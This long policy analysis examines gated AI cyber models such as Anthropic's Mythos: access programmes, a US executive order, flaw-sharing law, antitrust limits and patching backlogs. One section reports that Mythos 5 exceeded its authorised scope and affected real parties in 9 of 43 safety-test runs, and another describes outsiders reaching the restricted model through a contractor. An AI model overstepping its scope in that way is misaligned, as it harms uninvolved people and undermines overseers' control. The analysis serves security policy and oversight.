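President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter. He had delayed an earlier version in May. The order gave officials until 1 August to design a voluntary process for models with advanced hacking abilities.

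A participating developer can ask whether its model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of the model's cyber capabilities. If the model qualifies, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government then work together to choose those partners.

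The government's 30 days of access come before the release to members, which may come long before any release to the public. If a developer wanted its members to start on 1 October, it would give the government access at the beginning of September. Earlier drafts set the period at 90 days, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. The government would have to accept some of a member's duties, including confidentiality, cybersecurity and protection against untrustworthy staff.

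The order also directs the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". Officials could therefore propose organisations that a developer might overlook, but the order doesn't oblige the developer to accept them.

All of this is voluntary for developers. The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model. But that limit applies only to that section, and ten days later Lutnick demanded a licence under a different law. A developer that declines to take part in the voluntary process may therefore still face a licence requirement under another law.

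The order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so an excluded organisation could not use it to challenge the decision. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* quotes Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, who warned that the government's role could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. The Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic makes the concern credible, though it doesn't show that officials have kept any organisation off a membership list for political reasons. Published criteria and a written reason for each refusal would make such abuse easier to detect.

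There is a reasonable case for giving officials some say. They may know from classified intelligence that a foreign state has broken into an applicant's network or secretly controls one of the applicant's owners, and a developer's own checks could easily miss this. Officials could warn the developer about such cases without having to approve the whole list.

### A framework that outsiders cannot read

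The administration finished the framework on time. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on 3 August that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day, but the official who confirmed this gave no details. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that meeting. The text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

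The framework exists, but outsiders can't tell whether it adds the missing criteria or what happens when a developer and the government disagree about a partner. A smaller developer that wasn't invited to the briefing would therefore find it hard to decide whether to take part. Semafor expected the framework to resemble tests already under way. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in 2024 to let a government centre test their models, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements before the order, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. If the framework only continues those tests, it may have changed little about who gets access.

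The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified several ways a voluntary process could fail. Major developers could decline to join, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, or 30 days could be too short to find the risks. Developers seem less likely to decline after June, when they saw what the Commerce Department can do.

The government's most visible regular role is reviewing applicants for Specialized Access, the highest tier of Anthropic's programme, which is for the most dangerous work. Officials can therefore influence, and perhaps delay, admission to that tier. Anthropic chooses most other members itself.

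A later agreement, the voluntary White House Accord of 29 September, concerns the developers' own conduct more than their choice of members. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that companies promise internal controls, outside audits and oversight by a board committee. They also promise to ensure that their models do not break into computer systems in unintended ways. The companies choose their own auditors, and the accord sets no single method of testing.

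### How Gold Eagle handles findings

Executive Order 14409 also created a clearinghouse for flaws found with AI, which began in July under the name Gold Eagle. The Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department manage it, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. Participation is voluntary, but Gold Eagle gives the government some influence over what happens to members' findings, regardless of who chose the members.

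An organisation that uses AI to find flaws can report them to Gold Eagle, which checks whether each one is real and whether someone else has already reported it. It passes confirmed flaws to the software's maker through VINCE, a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University that CISA already used for coordinated disclosure. Gold Eagle also ranks flaws by urgency and is meant to get repair information to government agencies and infrastructure operators more quickly. Under the order, it should also coordinate the search for flaws so that organisations don't waste time scanning the same code.

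Suppose 40 members scan a popular open-source library and each reports the same ten flaws. Without a clearinghouse, the library's volunteers might receive 400 reports. Gold Eagle could reduce these to ten and put the most dangerous first. But the volunteers would still have to write and test ten repairs, which is the slower part, as Anthropic's backlog of reported but unpatched flaws shows. At a security conference in August, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization", which means accepting that some flaws will wait.

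Gold Eagle does not replace existing disclosure programmes. CISA tells people who find flaws by traditional means to keep using VINCE directly. An organisation that discovers an attack in progress must still report it through the usual channels, because reporting a flaw does not count as reporting an incident.

A central collection of unrepaired flaws would be a valuable target, as the Congressional Research Service has pointed out. It also noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in fiscal year 2027. Members may also worry that the Defense Department or an intelligence agency would use a flaw in an attack before the software's maker repaired it. Gold Eagle could reduce both risks by sending each confirmed flaw to the maker immediately and deleting technical details it no longer needs.

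### What CISA 2015 protects

Companies that share information about flaws take legal risks. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) reduces those risks but does not require anyone to share. It covers cyber threat indicators, such as a description of an attack method, and defensive measures, such as a rule that blocks the attack, whether companies share them with one another or with the government. The law also protects companies that monitor their own systems for threats.

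The table shows how the law applies to a power company that uses a gated model to find a flaw in its own control software and tells other utilities and the government about it. It draws on Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) and the briefing on Mondaq.

| Legal risk | Protection | Effect for the power company |
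|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | No liability for sharing or monitoring that follows the law's conditions | A customer could not successfully sue it merely for sending the warning |
| Antitrust | Competitors may exchange cybersecurity information | It can compare flaws with a rival, but not prices |
| Public records | Exemption from federal, state and local disclosure laws | A journalist could not use those laws to get the report from an agency |
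| Regulatory use | Limits on how agencies use the information, including for enforcement | A regulator could not use the report itself as grounds for a fine |
| Loss of legal privilege or trade secrets | Sharing does not give up either | It can still claim confidentiality in a later court case |

The limit on regulatory use addresses the fear that led NERC to separate E-ISAC from its compliance staff. But a regulator could presumably still act on a violation it discovered by other means.

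A finding made with a gated model generally fits the definitions in CISA 2015. The law defines a cyber threat indicator as information needed to describe or identify certain threats, including security vulnerabilities and methods of exploiting them. The definition does not depend on whether a person or a machine found the flaw. A patch, or a setting that blocks an attack, can qualify as a defensive measure.

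Other material from the model is harder to classify. The full transcript of a search for flaws may contain customer records or business plans that are not needed to understand the flaw, and the law requires companies to remove unrelated personal information they know about before sharing. A general remark that the model is good at attacking a certain kind of software may be too vague to count as an indicator. Lawyers writing on Mondaq advised organisations to check whether the law covers everything they plan to do through Gold Eagle and, if it does not, to look for protection in Gold Eagle's participation terms. A member would be safest sharing a short description of the flaw without the transcript.

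CISA 2015 also leaves private contracts in force. A member that promised a developer to keep information about the developer's model secret is still bound by that promise, even if the law would otherwise protect the disclosure.

### A law that keeps expiring

Congress set CISA 2015 to expire after ten years, and has since renewed it only for months at a time. Each renewal was part of a government funding bill, so whether the law stays in force has depended on disputes that had little to do with cybersecurity.

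| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The original law expired |
| 12 November 2025 | Congress revived it until 30 January 2026 |
| 3 February 2026 | After a second, shorter lapse, the president signed an extension to 30 September 2026 |
| 2 September 2026 | The president signed a temporary funding law that extended it to 11 December 2026 |

CISA 2015 was therefore still in force in early December 2026 but was due to expire on the 11th. On 30 November, Congress had no agreed plan for the next funding bill, although another temporary one appeared inevitable, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*. The deadline still stood on 3 December, according to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026). Even if Congress passed a bill to keep the government open, CISA 2015 could lapse unless the bill extended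 it too.

MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House of Representatives included an extension of the cyber information sharing law to 2035 in its annual defence bill, along with a definition of AI and provisions on AI used strictly for cybersecurity. In November, 35 business associations asked Congress to keep the extension. The Senate had not begun debating its own version of the bill because a vote to start debate failed in July. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the law, has held up a long renewal because he wants changes to protect free speech, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

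Sharing would still be legal after a lapse. Companies could continue under their contracts, as NERC said E-ISAC would, but their lawyers would have to reconsider each risk in the table. The February 2026 extension was retroactive to the original expiry date, which helped companies that had shared information during the gaps. A company deciding whether to report a flaw on 12 December could not count on Congress to make another extension retroactive.

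Losing CISA 2015 would probably hurt Gold Eagle more than it would hurt an established ISAC. In July several industry associations told House leaders that the administration had made clear the clearinghouse depended on the law and would be "fundamentally at risk" without it. The associations were arguing for renewal, so they had a reason to stress the danger. Still, a new body that asks companies to report unrepaired flaws to the Defense Department needs legal assurances more than one whose members have exchanged warnings for 25 years. Gold Eagle could write confidentiality into its participation terms, but that would probably not protect a company from lawsuits by outsiders or from antitrust law.

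### Governments outside the United States

The British government has sought access to new models mainly to test them. Its AI Security Institute examined Fable 5's safeguards before the June release. But Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, and ITPro described this as the first time the company had left it out of pre-release testing. If the report is correct, Britain's access depended on Anthropic's agreement, which their long cooperation did not guarantee. The report alone doesn't establish that the US government was behind the decision.

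The European Union has been in a similar position. Its agency ENISA reportedly had access to Mythos because Anthropic chose to admit it. Lutnick's order of 12 June covered any destination worldwide, so a European agency would have needed both Anthropic's invitation and an American licence to use Mythos 5. A foreign government that wants reliable access therefore has to negotiate with the US government as well as the developer.

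By contrast, China's flaw-reporting rule gives the government power over the flaws that companies in China find, whichever model they use, but not over whom an American developer admits. Chinese companies are also building their own tools. Keven Knight, who runs the security firm Talion, told ITPro that the Chinese company 360 Security Technology had launched a platform in June that "mirrors Mythos". If it performs as well as he suggests, the Chinese government could decide under its own laws who gets access, and an American export ban would matter much less.

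## Who is left out, and does exclusion harm security or competition?

Security companies, Indian payment firms and the US government's own cybersecurity agency lacked access to Mythos Preview in its first weeks. Giving a small group early access can still protect outsiders, but only if members fix software that outsiders use, and do so before attackers get comparable models. Competition law rarely requires a developer acting alone to admit anyone. It becomes a bigger constraint when members help decide whether their rivals get in.

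### Who lacked access, and what they argued

Axios reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Three Indian payment companies, One97, Razorpay and Pine Labs, wanted to look for flaws in their own systems, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026). The Tech Portal says that Nasscom, the trade body for India's software industry, reportedly argued in a letter to Anthropic that Indian companies maintain code used worldwide. Outlook Business' *Why India Is Seeking Access to Anthropic’s Mythos Despite Security Concerns*, which credits the Economic Times with the news of the letter, notes that the first group of about 40 companies given access included none from India.

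Nasscom bases its argument on Anthropic's own test, which was how many people an attack on a member's code could harm. The payment companies' argument fits that test less well, because a flaw in Razorpay's private code mainly endangers Razorpay's customers. But members are unlikely to find that flaw for Razorpay, since outsiders can't normally scan private code.

In June Anthropic gave a single-digit number of Indian organisations, public and private, access to Mythos, according to The Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*. A month later, *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (2026) reported that only the original Glasswing participants could use the newer Mythos 5. The article attributes this to continuing US export restrictions, although the Commerce Department had reportedly lifted them on 30 June. S Krishnan, the top official at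 India's IT ministry, spoke of testing critical code with other models that he considered 60–70% as capable as Mythos. Such testing would help, but an attacker who later gets a better model could find flaws the weaker ones missed.

CISA's absence was odder, because infrastructure operators look to the agency for warnings and advice on what to fix first. In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited two sources who said CISA lacked Mythos Preview, while the NSA was already using it. CISA declined to comment. Anthropic may not have been the obstacle, since it had briefed CISA on the model, the White House's national cyber director was negotiating access for civilian agencies, and CISA had lost more than a third of its staff. By June, according to Defense One (2026), CISA was about to get access, but federal technology officials were complaining privately that the cyber director's office had not adequately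 briefed them on how to use the model.

Smaller security companies have a commercial complaint. Madhavi Singh noted on the competition policy site ProMarket in April that Glasswing included the large security company CrowdStrike but not its smaller rivals. Meta, Oracle and OpenAI were missing too, so size did not guarantee a place. Jaya Baloo, an executive at the security company Aisle, argues in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* that limits on access can widen the gap between well-resourced organisations and everyone else.

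*The dual use gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar point about open-source maintainers and local governments, which may lack the expertise and staff to respond, as well as the tools. During Glasswing's first months, volunteer maintainers received reports of flaws that members had found with Mythos, but most could not use Mythos to check the reports or test a repair. Since October, individual maintainers have been able to apply for the lowest tier of Anthropic's programme.

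### The case for a head start

The argument for favouring some defenders predates Glasswing. *Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino and colleagues, 2025) proposed "differential access", which means shaping who can use AI cyber capabilities to give defenders an advantage over attackers. IAPS, the think tank that published the report, describes a range of approaches. For low-risk capabilities, developers should promote wide adoption. For medium-risk ones, they should control distribution and prioritise certain defenders. The most restrictive approach denies access by default but still allows for defender access, so that defenders can prepare for attackers with similar tools.

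Differential access helps people outside the vetted group if members protect many others, fixes spread quickly, and attackers do not soon obtain equally capable models. It does not mean restricting every strong model to a small group.

The first of these premises holds for widely used software. When Microsoft repairs Windows, a hospital outside Glasswing benefits once it installs the update. IAPS's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* accepts that the programmes help all defenders in this way, but finds that federal agencies and critical infrastructure appear less involved. It also warns that developers design their programmes without seeing the classified intelligence on who is attacking whom. The first premise fails for private code, like that of the Indian payment companies, and for systems that their owners have set up badly.

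Fixes spread far too slowly to support the argument, at least in open-source software, as Anthropic's backlog of unpatched reports shows. Members that own their code can move faster because they don't have to wait for a volunteer. The researchers who coined the term "differential access" wrote in Lawfare that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a concrete strategy for turning access into working defences at the organisations that need them most.

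### How long does the head start last?

In June, Anthropic estimated that many other companies would catch up within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. On that estimate, the founding members of Glasswing, admitted in April, would have a head start of about 8 to 14 months. An organisation that joined when the three-tier programme opened on 6 October would have only 2 to 8 months.

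The UK AI Security Institute's July estimate was less reassuring, with two leading open-weight models trailing the frontier by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. If that lag held for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, an open-weight equivalent would appear between August and November 2026. The head start from early access to Mythos Preview might therefore have ended before many defenders could apply for it.

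Anthropic predicted when many companies would catch up, but an attacker needs only one good model, preferably one whose safeguards are easy to remove. However, a model that does well on test tasks may still be worse at finding new flaws in software that experts have studied for years. The lag could also have changed since July. The Institute's figure is probably the better guide to when the danger starts, and Anthropic's is probably better for when it becomes widespread.

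Whether either period is long enough depends on how long repairs take. If a member needs one month to find a flaw, the maintainer needs three to patch it, and hospitals need another four to install the patch, the whole repair takes eight months. A repair begun by a founding member in April would finish in December, just as Anthropic's window opens but after the Institute's has closed. One begun by a member admitted in October would finish the following June, at the end of Anthropic's window.

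Each new gated model gives members another head start, because they can look for flaws that older models missed. But it doesn't extend the time for repairing flaws that the older models could find. Once open-weight models can do what a gated model did a year earlier, attackers can get that help even if developers still refuse it to a hospital. Developers should therefore review each restriction when a comparable open model appears, and loosen it for defenders first.

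The short window also affects whom to admit. An organisation that will install fixes within weeks gains more from early access than a more important one that takes a year to do so. A slow admission process uses up the time that restricting access is meant to provide.

### When does choosing customers become unlawful exclusion?

In the United States, a company acting alone can generally choose its customers. Anthropic may turn down a testing firm because the firm's login security is weak, or because vetting the firm would cost too much. A company with monopoly power has less freedom, since a refusal meant to preserve the monopoly can be illegal. But an applicant would find such a case hard to prove against Anthropic while OpenAI offers a competing programme.

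Agreements between competitors receive more scrutiny under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court struck down a news agency's rules that let member newspapers obstruct applications from their own competitors. But the Court does not automatically condemn every joint refusal to deal. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), which concerned a buying cooperative that had expelled a member, it said that courts should normally weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. A group faces harsher treatment if it has market power or exclusive access to something its rivals need to compete.

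The table applies these principles to a security vendor that wants access to a gated model. The outcomes are likely rather than certain, because no court appears to have ruled on admission to an AI access programme.

| How the vendor is refused | Likely position under US law |
|---|---|
| The developer applies its own security rules | Ordinary business |
| The developer refuses because the vendor competes with its own scanning product | Usually lawful, but riskier if the developer has monopoly power |
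| Members tell the developer about the vendor's past leaks, and the developer decides for itself | Probably lawful if the information is accurate and relevant |
| Members vote on the application, and some of them compete with the vendor | Open to challenge, especially if no similar model is available |
| Several members agree to leave unless the developer rejects the vendor | The strongest case of an unlawful boycott |

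Singh argues that Glasswing is clearly a joint arrangement and risks being an illegal refusal to deal. Her example is Google, which could use Mythos to secure its browser while competitors could not. If the model later became public, the competitors' products would be easier to break into. The competitive harm is plausible, but her legal argument depends on members having agreed to exclude others, and the public record shows that Anthropic chose the members. Her concern about private exchanges of best practices was stronger in April than it is now, because Anthropic has since allowed members to share what they learn with outsiders.

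She also wanted members to use the model only to make systems more resilient, not to improve their commercial products. Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction, announcing in August that it was working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into the products they sell. This brings the model's benefits to many more customers, but a vendor without access now has to compete against products that contain it.

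### What the 2014 statement covers

US antitrust agencies have long accepted that competitors may exchange information about cyberattacks. In 2000 the Justice Department raised no objection to a power industry body's plan to exchange data on attacks. The participants had promised not to discuss prices, purchasing or future product innovation. In 2014 the department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued a joint policy statement that distinguished technical threat information from sensitive business information such as prices and future plans.

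The 2014 cybersecurity statement still appears to stand. In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, but the Justice Department said in a footnote that the withdrawal did not affect the statement. The department repeated that "properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns". In September 2026 its antitrust chief, Stanley Woodward, alluded to the statement when he discussed cooperation on AI safety, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

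The statement covers what members may tell each other but gives little guidance on whom they may exclude. CISA 2015's antitrust protection has the same limitation. The agencies could address exclusion in new guidance. In February the FTC asked for comments on replacing the withdrawn guidelines, and several groups discussed exclusion. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which favours free markets, wants a safe harbour (protection from enforcement) for work on AI security. But it quotes Alden Abbott, a former FTC general counsel, who would deny that protection to "exclusionary access rules lacking technical or investment-based justification". The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Provides Comprehensive Analysis of Competitor Collaborations to FTC and DOJ* opposes safe harbours altogether.

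Abbott's test would suit access programmes. Requiring every member to use company-controlled devices has a technical justification. A rule barring companies with fewer than 500 employees would also need one, and "large companies are safer" probably wouldn't be enough.

Members that jointly exclude a rival may not be able to rely on good intentions as a defence. *AI & Antitrust* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) surveys antitrust experts on whether AI companies may jointly slow their releases. One contributor says a Supreme Court case about professional engineers arguably stops agencies from excusing harm to competition because of some other benefit, such as safety. Most of the experts rejected a special exemption for AI companies but thought guidance would help.

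### A refusal in Europe

European law can require a dominant company to supply a competitor, but only under strict conditions. The leading authority is *Bronner* (1998), in which an Austrian newspaper publisher wanted to use a larger rival's home delivery network. The EU's Court of Justice held that a refusal is an abuse only if it is likely to eliminate all competition from the applicant, has no objective justification, and concerns something indispensable to the applicant's business. The applicant must show that there is no actual or potential substitute.

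A European security vendor refused by Anthropic would struggle with each part of this test, because it could apply to OpenAI or use an open-weight model instead, and Anthropic would cite security as its justification. The vendor's case would be strongest just after Anthropic released a gated model that no other model could match. The security case for restricting the model would also be strongest then, so a court would have to look closely at why Anthropic thought this particular vendor was dangerous.

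More recent rulings have narrowed *Bronner*, which Bird & Bird's *Competitive Edge Newsletter May 2025* (2025) presents as essential reading for companies that control data or digital infrastructure. In a 2025 case about Google's Android Auto, the Court of Justice ruled that an applicant need not prove that access is indispensable if the dominant company built its platform for others to use. A developer that invites security vendors to build products on its gated model might fall under this rule. But the Court also accepted that a threat to the platform's security can justify refusing access. A developer that refuses on this ground would need evidence of the threat, so it has a reason to record why it rejected each applicant.

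### What would make refusals fairer?

Some remedies help an applicant challenge a refusal, while others give defenders much of the benefit without membership. Each has a cost.

| Remedy | What it would improve | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Applicants know what to prepare, and outsiders can spot favouritism | Impostors know what to fake |
| Reasons for refusal | Honest applicants can correct mistakes | Detailed reasons may reveal intelligence or fraud checks |
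| Appeals | A second reviewer catches errors | Staff time, and some hostile applicants will succeed |
| Independent admission panel | The developer's commercial interests have less influence | Slower decisions, and more people see sensitive applications |
| Credits for maintainers | Volunteers and nonprofits can afford to scan their code | Credits don't pay people to write repairs |
| Access through security vendors | Small organisations get patches and alerts without prompting the model | Admitted vendors gain an advantage over their rivals |

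Anthropic already publishes fairly detailed criteria for its tiers. Giving rejected applicants reasons would be the next easy improvement. A developer could name the category of the problem, such as identity, security controls or evidence of past work, without revealing how it detected the problem. If the reason is classified, the developer could at least tell the applicant that reapplying would be pointless.

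Appeals are more useful in some tiers than in others. If a developer has refused 980 honest applicants and 20 hostile ones, a second review that admits 30% of the honest applicants and 5% of the hostile ones would let in 294 defenders and one attacker. That is a reasonable trade-off under Anthropic's Defense Access, where the safeguards still block most full attacks. In the Red Team tier, the one attacker could do far more damage, so the developer should require new evidence before it reconsiders a refusal.

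The reviewers on an independent panel should have no stake in the applicant's market, because a panel of existing members would recreate the problem in the *Associated Press* case. The developer would still have to monitor the organisations the panel admitted, and might be blamed if they carried out attacks, so it will probably insist on a veto. The panel could require a written security reason for each veto and publish how often the developer used it.

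Credits do more to reduce the cost of using a model than to widen access to it. In August Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security, after $4 million in direct donations through Glasswing. The fund pays in Claude credits and is starting with a few larger grants, so a lone volunteer may have to wait. Cash for the maintainer's time would often help more, since fixing vulnerabilities takes longer than finding them.

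Access through vendors could reach the most organisations, since hospitals and utilities already buy security products. To limit the harm to competition, a developer could offer the same terms to every vendor that meets its published security requirements. The International Center for Law & Economics similarly suggests that regulators should treat joint work on safety standards favourably if it stays "open and nondiscriminatory". Equal terms for vendors do little for a bank that needs to prompt the model itself to test an unusual private system.

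Organisations without access need a faster way to get it in an emergency. A proposal published in War on the Rocks would give federal agencies, infrastructure operators and cleared contractors verified, logged and auditable access, with emergency onboarding after a major incident. A developer could check such organisations in advance and leave their accounts switched off. A water company under attack could then start using the model within hours, and the developer could switch the account off again once the company had recovered.

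## Do the gates hold, and what have members achieved?

Unauthorised users had access to Mythos Preview from the day Anthropic announced it. By October, members had reported at least 129,000 flaws found with Anthropic's gated models, a total they verified themselves. Maintainers and software owners had released patches for only a small share of those flaws.

### Unauthorised use from launch day

On 7 April, the day Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, a handful of outsiders began using the company's restricted Mythos model. They belonged to a private Discord chat group that gathers information about unreleased AI models. Bloomberg reported the access on 21 April, after the group gave it screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*.

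The group got in through an Anthropic contractor that employed one of those involved. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group guessed where the model was hosted, partly from details of Anthropic's practices that hackers had earlier obtained from the AI training startup Mercor. Weak security at these two outside companies seems to have helped the group get in.

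Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or spread beyond that environment. It did not say who the users were, what they had asked the model to do or whether they had saved its answers.

The group had reportedly used the model regularly for two weeks and still had access when Bloomberg published its story. The group said it was motivated by curiosity, and Bloomberg reported that it had not used the model for cyberattacks. This is plausible, because people planning an attack would be unlikely to demonstrate their access to a journalist, but it is little evidence of what anyone who got in and kept quiet might have done. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that China must already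 have breached the model if a random online forum could. That is a guess, because the incident shows that the model was poorly protected but not that a foreign government had reached it.

No admission check would have stopped this group, because the contractor's employee never applied to join Glasswing. A developer would have to hold its own suppliers to the conditions it sets for members, such as named users and company-controlled devices. It should also ensure that no one can use a model just by knowing where it is hosted. Anthropic's reference to "a report claiming" access suggests that the company may have learned of the problem from journalists. Monitoring that looks for attacks may miss intruders who use a model for harmless tasks.

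Vetting users also does not keep the model within its instructions. 凤凰网's *Anthropic网安模型首次进入美政府云，早期计划发现至少12.9万个漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that in tests of Mythos 5 by the UK AI Security Institute, the model went beyond its authorised scope and affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Anthropic replied that the testers had deliberately connected the model to the internet and switched off the safeguards, which would otherwise have blocked and flagged such behaviour at once. That is reassuring about the public version, but members in the higher tiers use the model with many of the cyber safeguards lifted. A well-intentioned member could therefore still cause harm by leaving the model to work on a task unsupervised.

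### How the risk grows with membership

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each member independently has a 1% chance each year of leaking either access to the model or the details of an unpatched flaw. Each member then has a 99% chance of not leaking that year. The chance that none of the *n* members leaks is 0.99^*n*, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^*n*.

| Members | Chance of at least one leak in a year, at 1% each | The same, at 0.25% each |
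|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11% | 3% |
| 50 | 39% | 12% |
| 200 | 87% | 39% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 92% |

Glasswing grew from about 50 members to about 200 in June. At the illustrative rate, each member would have had to cut its risk to a quarter to keep the overall chance at 39%. Growth may well have raised the average risk per member instead, since a water utility usually has a smaller security team than Microsoft.

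The risk of a leak depends on the number of people with access as well as the number of organisations. Lindner thought that thousands of people across the first 40 or so companies probably had access, and that this made a leak nearly inevitable. Limiting approved users, as Anthropic's top tier does with its cap of 25, therefore reduces the risk without excluding any organisation. Offering the model through products that return only patches or alerts does the same.

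The formula is valid only if members' leaks are independent. But many members use the same cloud services, contractors and login systems, so a single failure could expose all of them. Suppose the only risk to 200 members is a shared contractor with a 1% chance of a breach each year. Each member still faces a 1% risk, but the chance of at least one leak falls from 87% to 1%, because either all 200 members leak or none do. The expected number of affected members is two a year in both cases, but a developer can contain one leak much more easily than 200 at once.

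A developer's own suppliers also create a risk, which does not depend on how many members it admits. If that risk were 5% a year, it would raise the total risk for 50 members from 39% to about 43%. The April breach came through a supplier, so admitting 20 organisations instead of 50 would not have prevented it.

The true rate for members could be well above or below 1%. Microsoft has publicly named only one leaker since it started MAPP in 2008, but it has suspected others, and many leaks probably go unnoticed.

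### What members say they have found

On 22 May Anthropic announced that it and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, a figure it repeated in June. After a month, most partners had each found hundreds in their own software. Cloudflare reported 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers did.

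Anthropic published examples and totals but withheld most details. Security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, a post on his blog Schneier on Security, that the company was just asking the public to trust it. Both positions are reasonable. Publishing thousands of unrepaired flaws would be reckless, but Anthropic could let an independent auditor inspect a random sample in confidence.

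The next total was much larger, at no fewer than 129,000 verified flaws found by partners between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source code had found about 5,500 more by October. The partners' figure comes from a survey that only 33 organisations answered, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, so they averaged about 3,900 flaws each.

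The jump from 10,000 to 129,000 overstates the programme's growth, because Anthropic counted only serious flaws in May but flaws of every severity in October. Members and Anthropic had rated just over 33,000 of the October flaws as high or critical, so the closest comparison is between 10,000 and 33,000.

Anthropic called the October figures a likely undercount and expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. Scaling up from 33 organisations to about 200 would multiply the figures by about six, so the claim is plausible if members that didn't reply achieved about as much as those that did. They may have achieved less, because an organisation that had found thousands of flaws would have more reason to answer the survey than one that had barely used the model.

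The figures reappeared on 1 December, Beijing time, when Anthropic announced that approved customers could use Mythos 5.2 on AWS GovCloud, a part of Amazon's cloud built for sensitive US government work. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic acknowledged that the members had verified the flaws themselves, without an independent audit. One member, the consulting firm Booz Allen, said that a single analyst had used Mythos Preview to examine eight production systems and 138 code repositories in 12 days. It estimated that without the model, a larger team would have needed several months. Booz Allen was judging its own project, and one of its executives was promoting the model for government use, so its account is better evidence of how much code the model can cover than of how much safer the systems became.

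By October, the software's owners and maintainers had released just over 9,300 patches, equal to about 7% of the combined total of about 135,000 flaws. Even if each patch had repaired a different serious flaw, about 70% of serious flaws would have remained. This backlog makes a breach of an access programme more dangerous, because an intruder with the same model could look for flaws that members have found but nobody has yet repaired.

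### Why the public ledger lists so few fixes

Anthropic publishes a dashboard and a ledger of the flaws its models find in open-source software. Scans produce candidates, which are suspected flaws that nobody has checked. Outside security firms test some of them, and Anthropic reports the confirmed ones to the maintainers, who may then write a patch. Anthropic also sends some candidates to maintainers without an independent check.

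Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has followed these records since the spring. In September he counted 2,736 entries on the ledger, of which 202 were fixed (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). By November the ledger had 7,349 entries but only 15 more fixes, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The table also uses early figures from eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* and Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*.

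| 2026 | Candidates | Patched, according to the dashboard | Marked as fixed on the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May to early June | 23,019 | 97 | 27 |
| Early September | 26,153 | 421 | 202 |
| Early November | 37,966 | 629 | 217 |

The ledger that Garrity treats as a test of whether Glasswing has lived up to its publicity covers Anthropic's own scanning of open-source code, not what members find in their own products. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than the ledger lists in total. If the 9,300 patches in October's total include those on the dashboard, over 8,600 must have come from elsewhere, presumably from members repairing their own software. Companies often make such repairs without announcing them. Birchtree's *AI thinks different* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the company had found and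 fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Those fixes would not belong on a ledger of open-source flaws.

The ledger also seems to miss fixes in open-source software. Between September and November, the dashboard's count of patches rose by 208 while the ledger's rose by 15. Garrity suspects that Anthropic relies on AI to keep the ledger and reviews it too little. Delay may explain some of the gap, since Anthropic waits before revealing details of a patched flaw. Even the dashboard's count may be too low, because some maintainers release a fix without a public notice and Anthropic then has to search for the patch.

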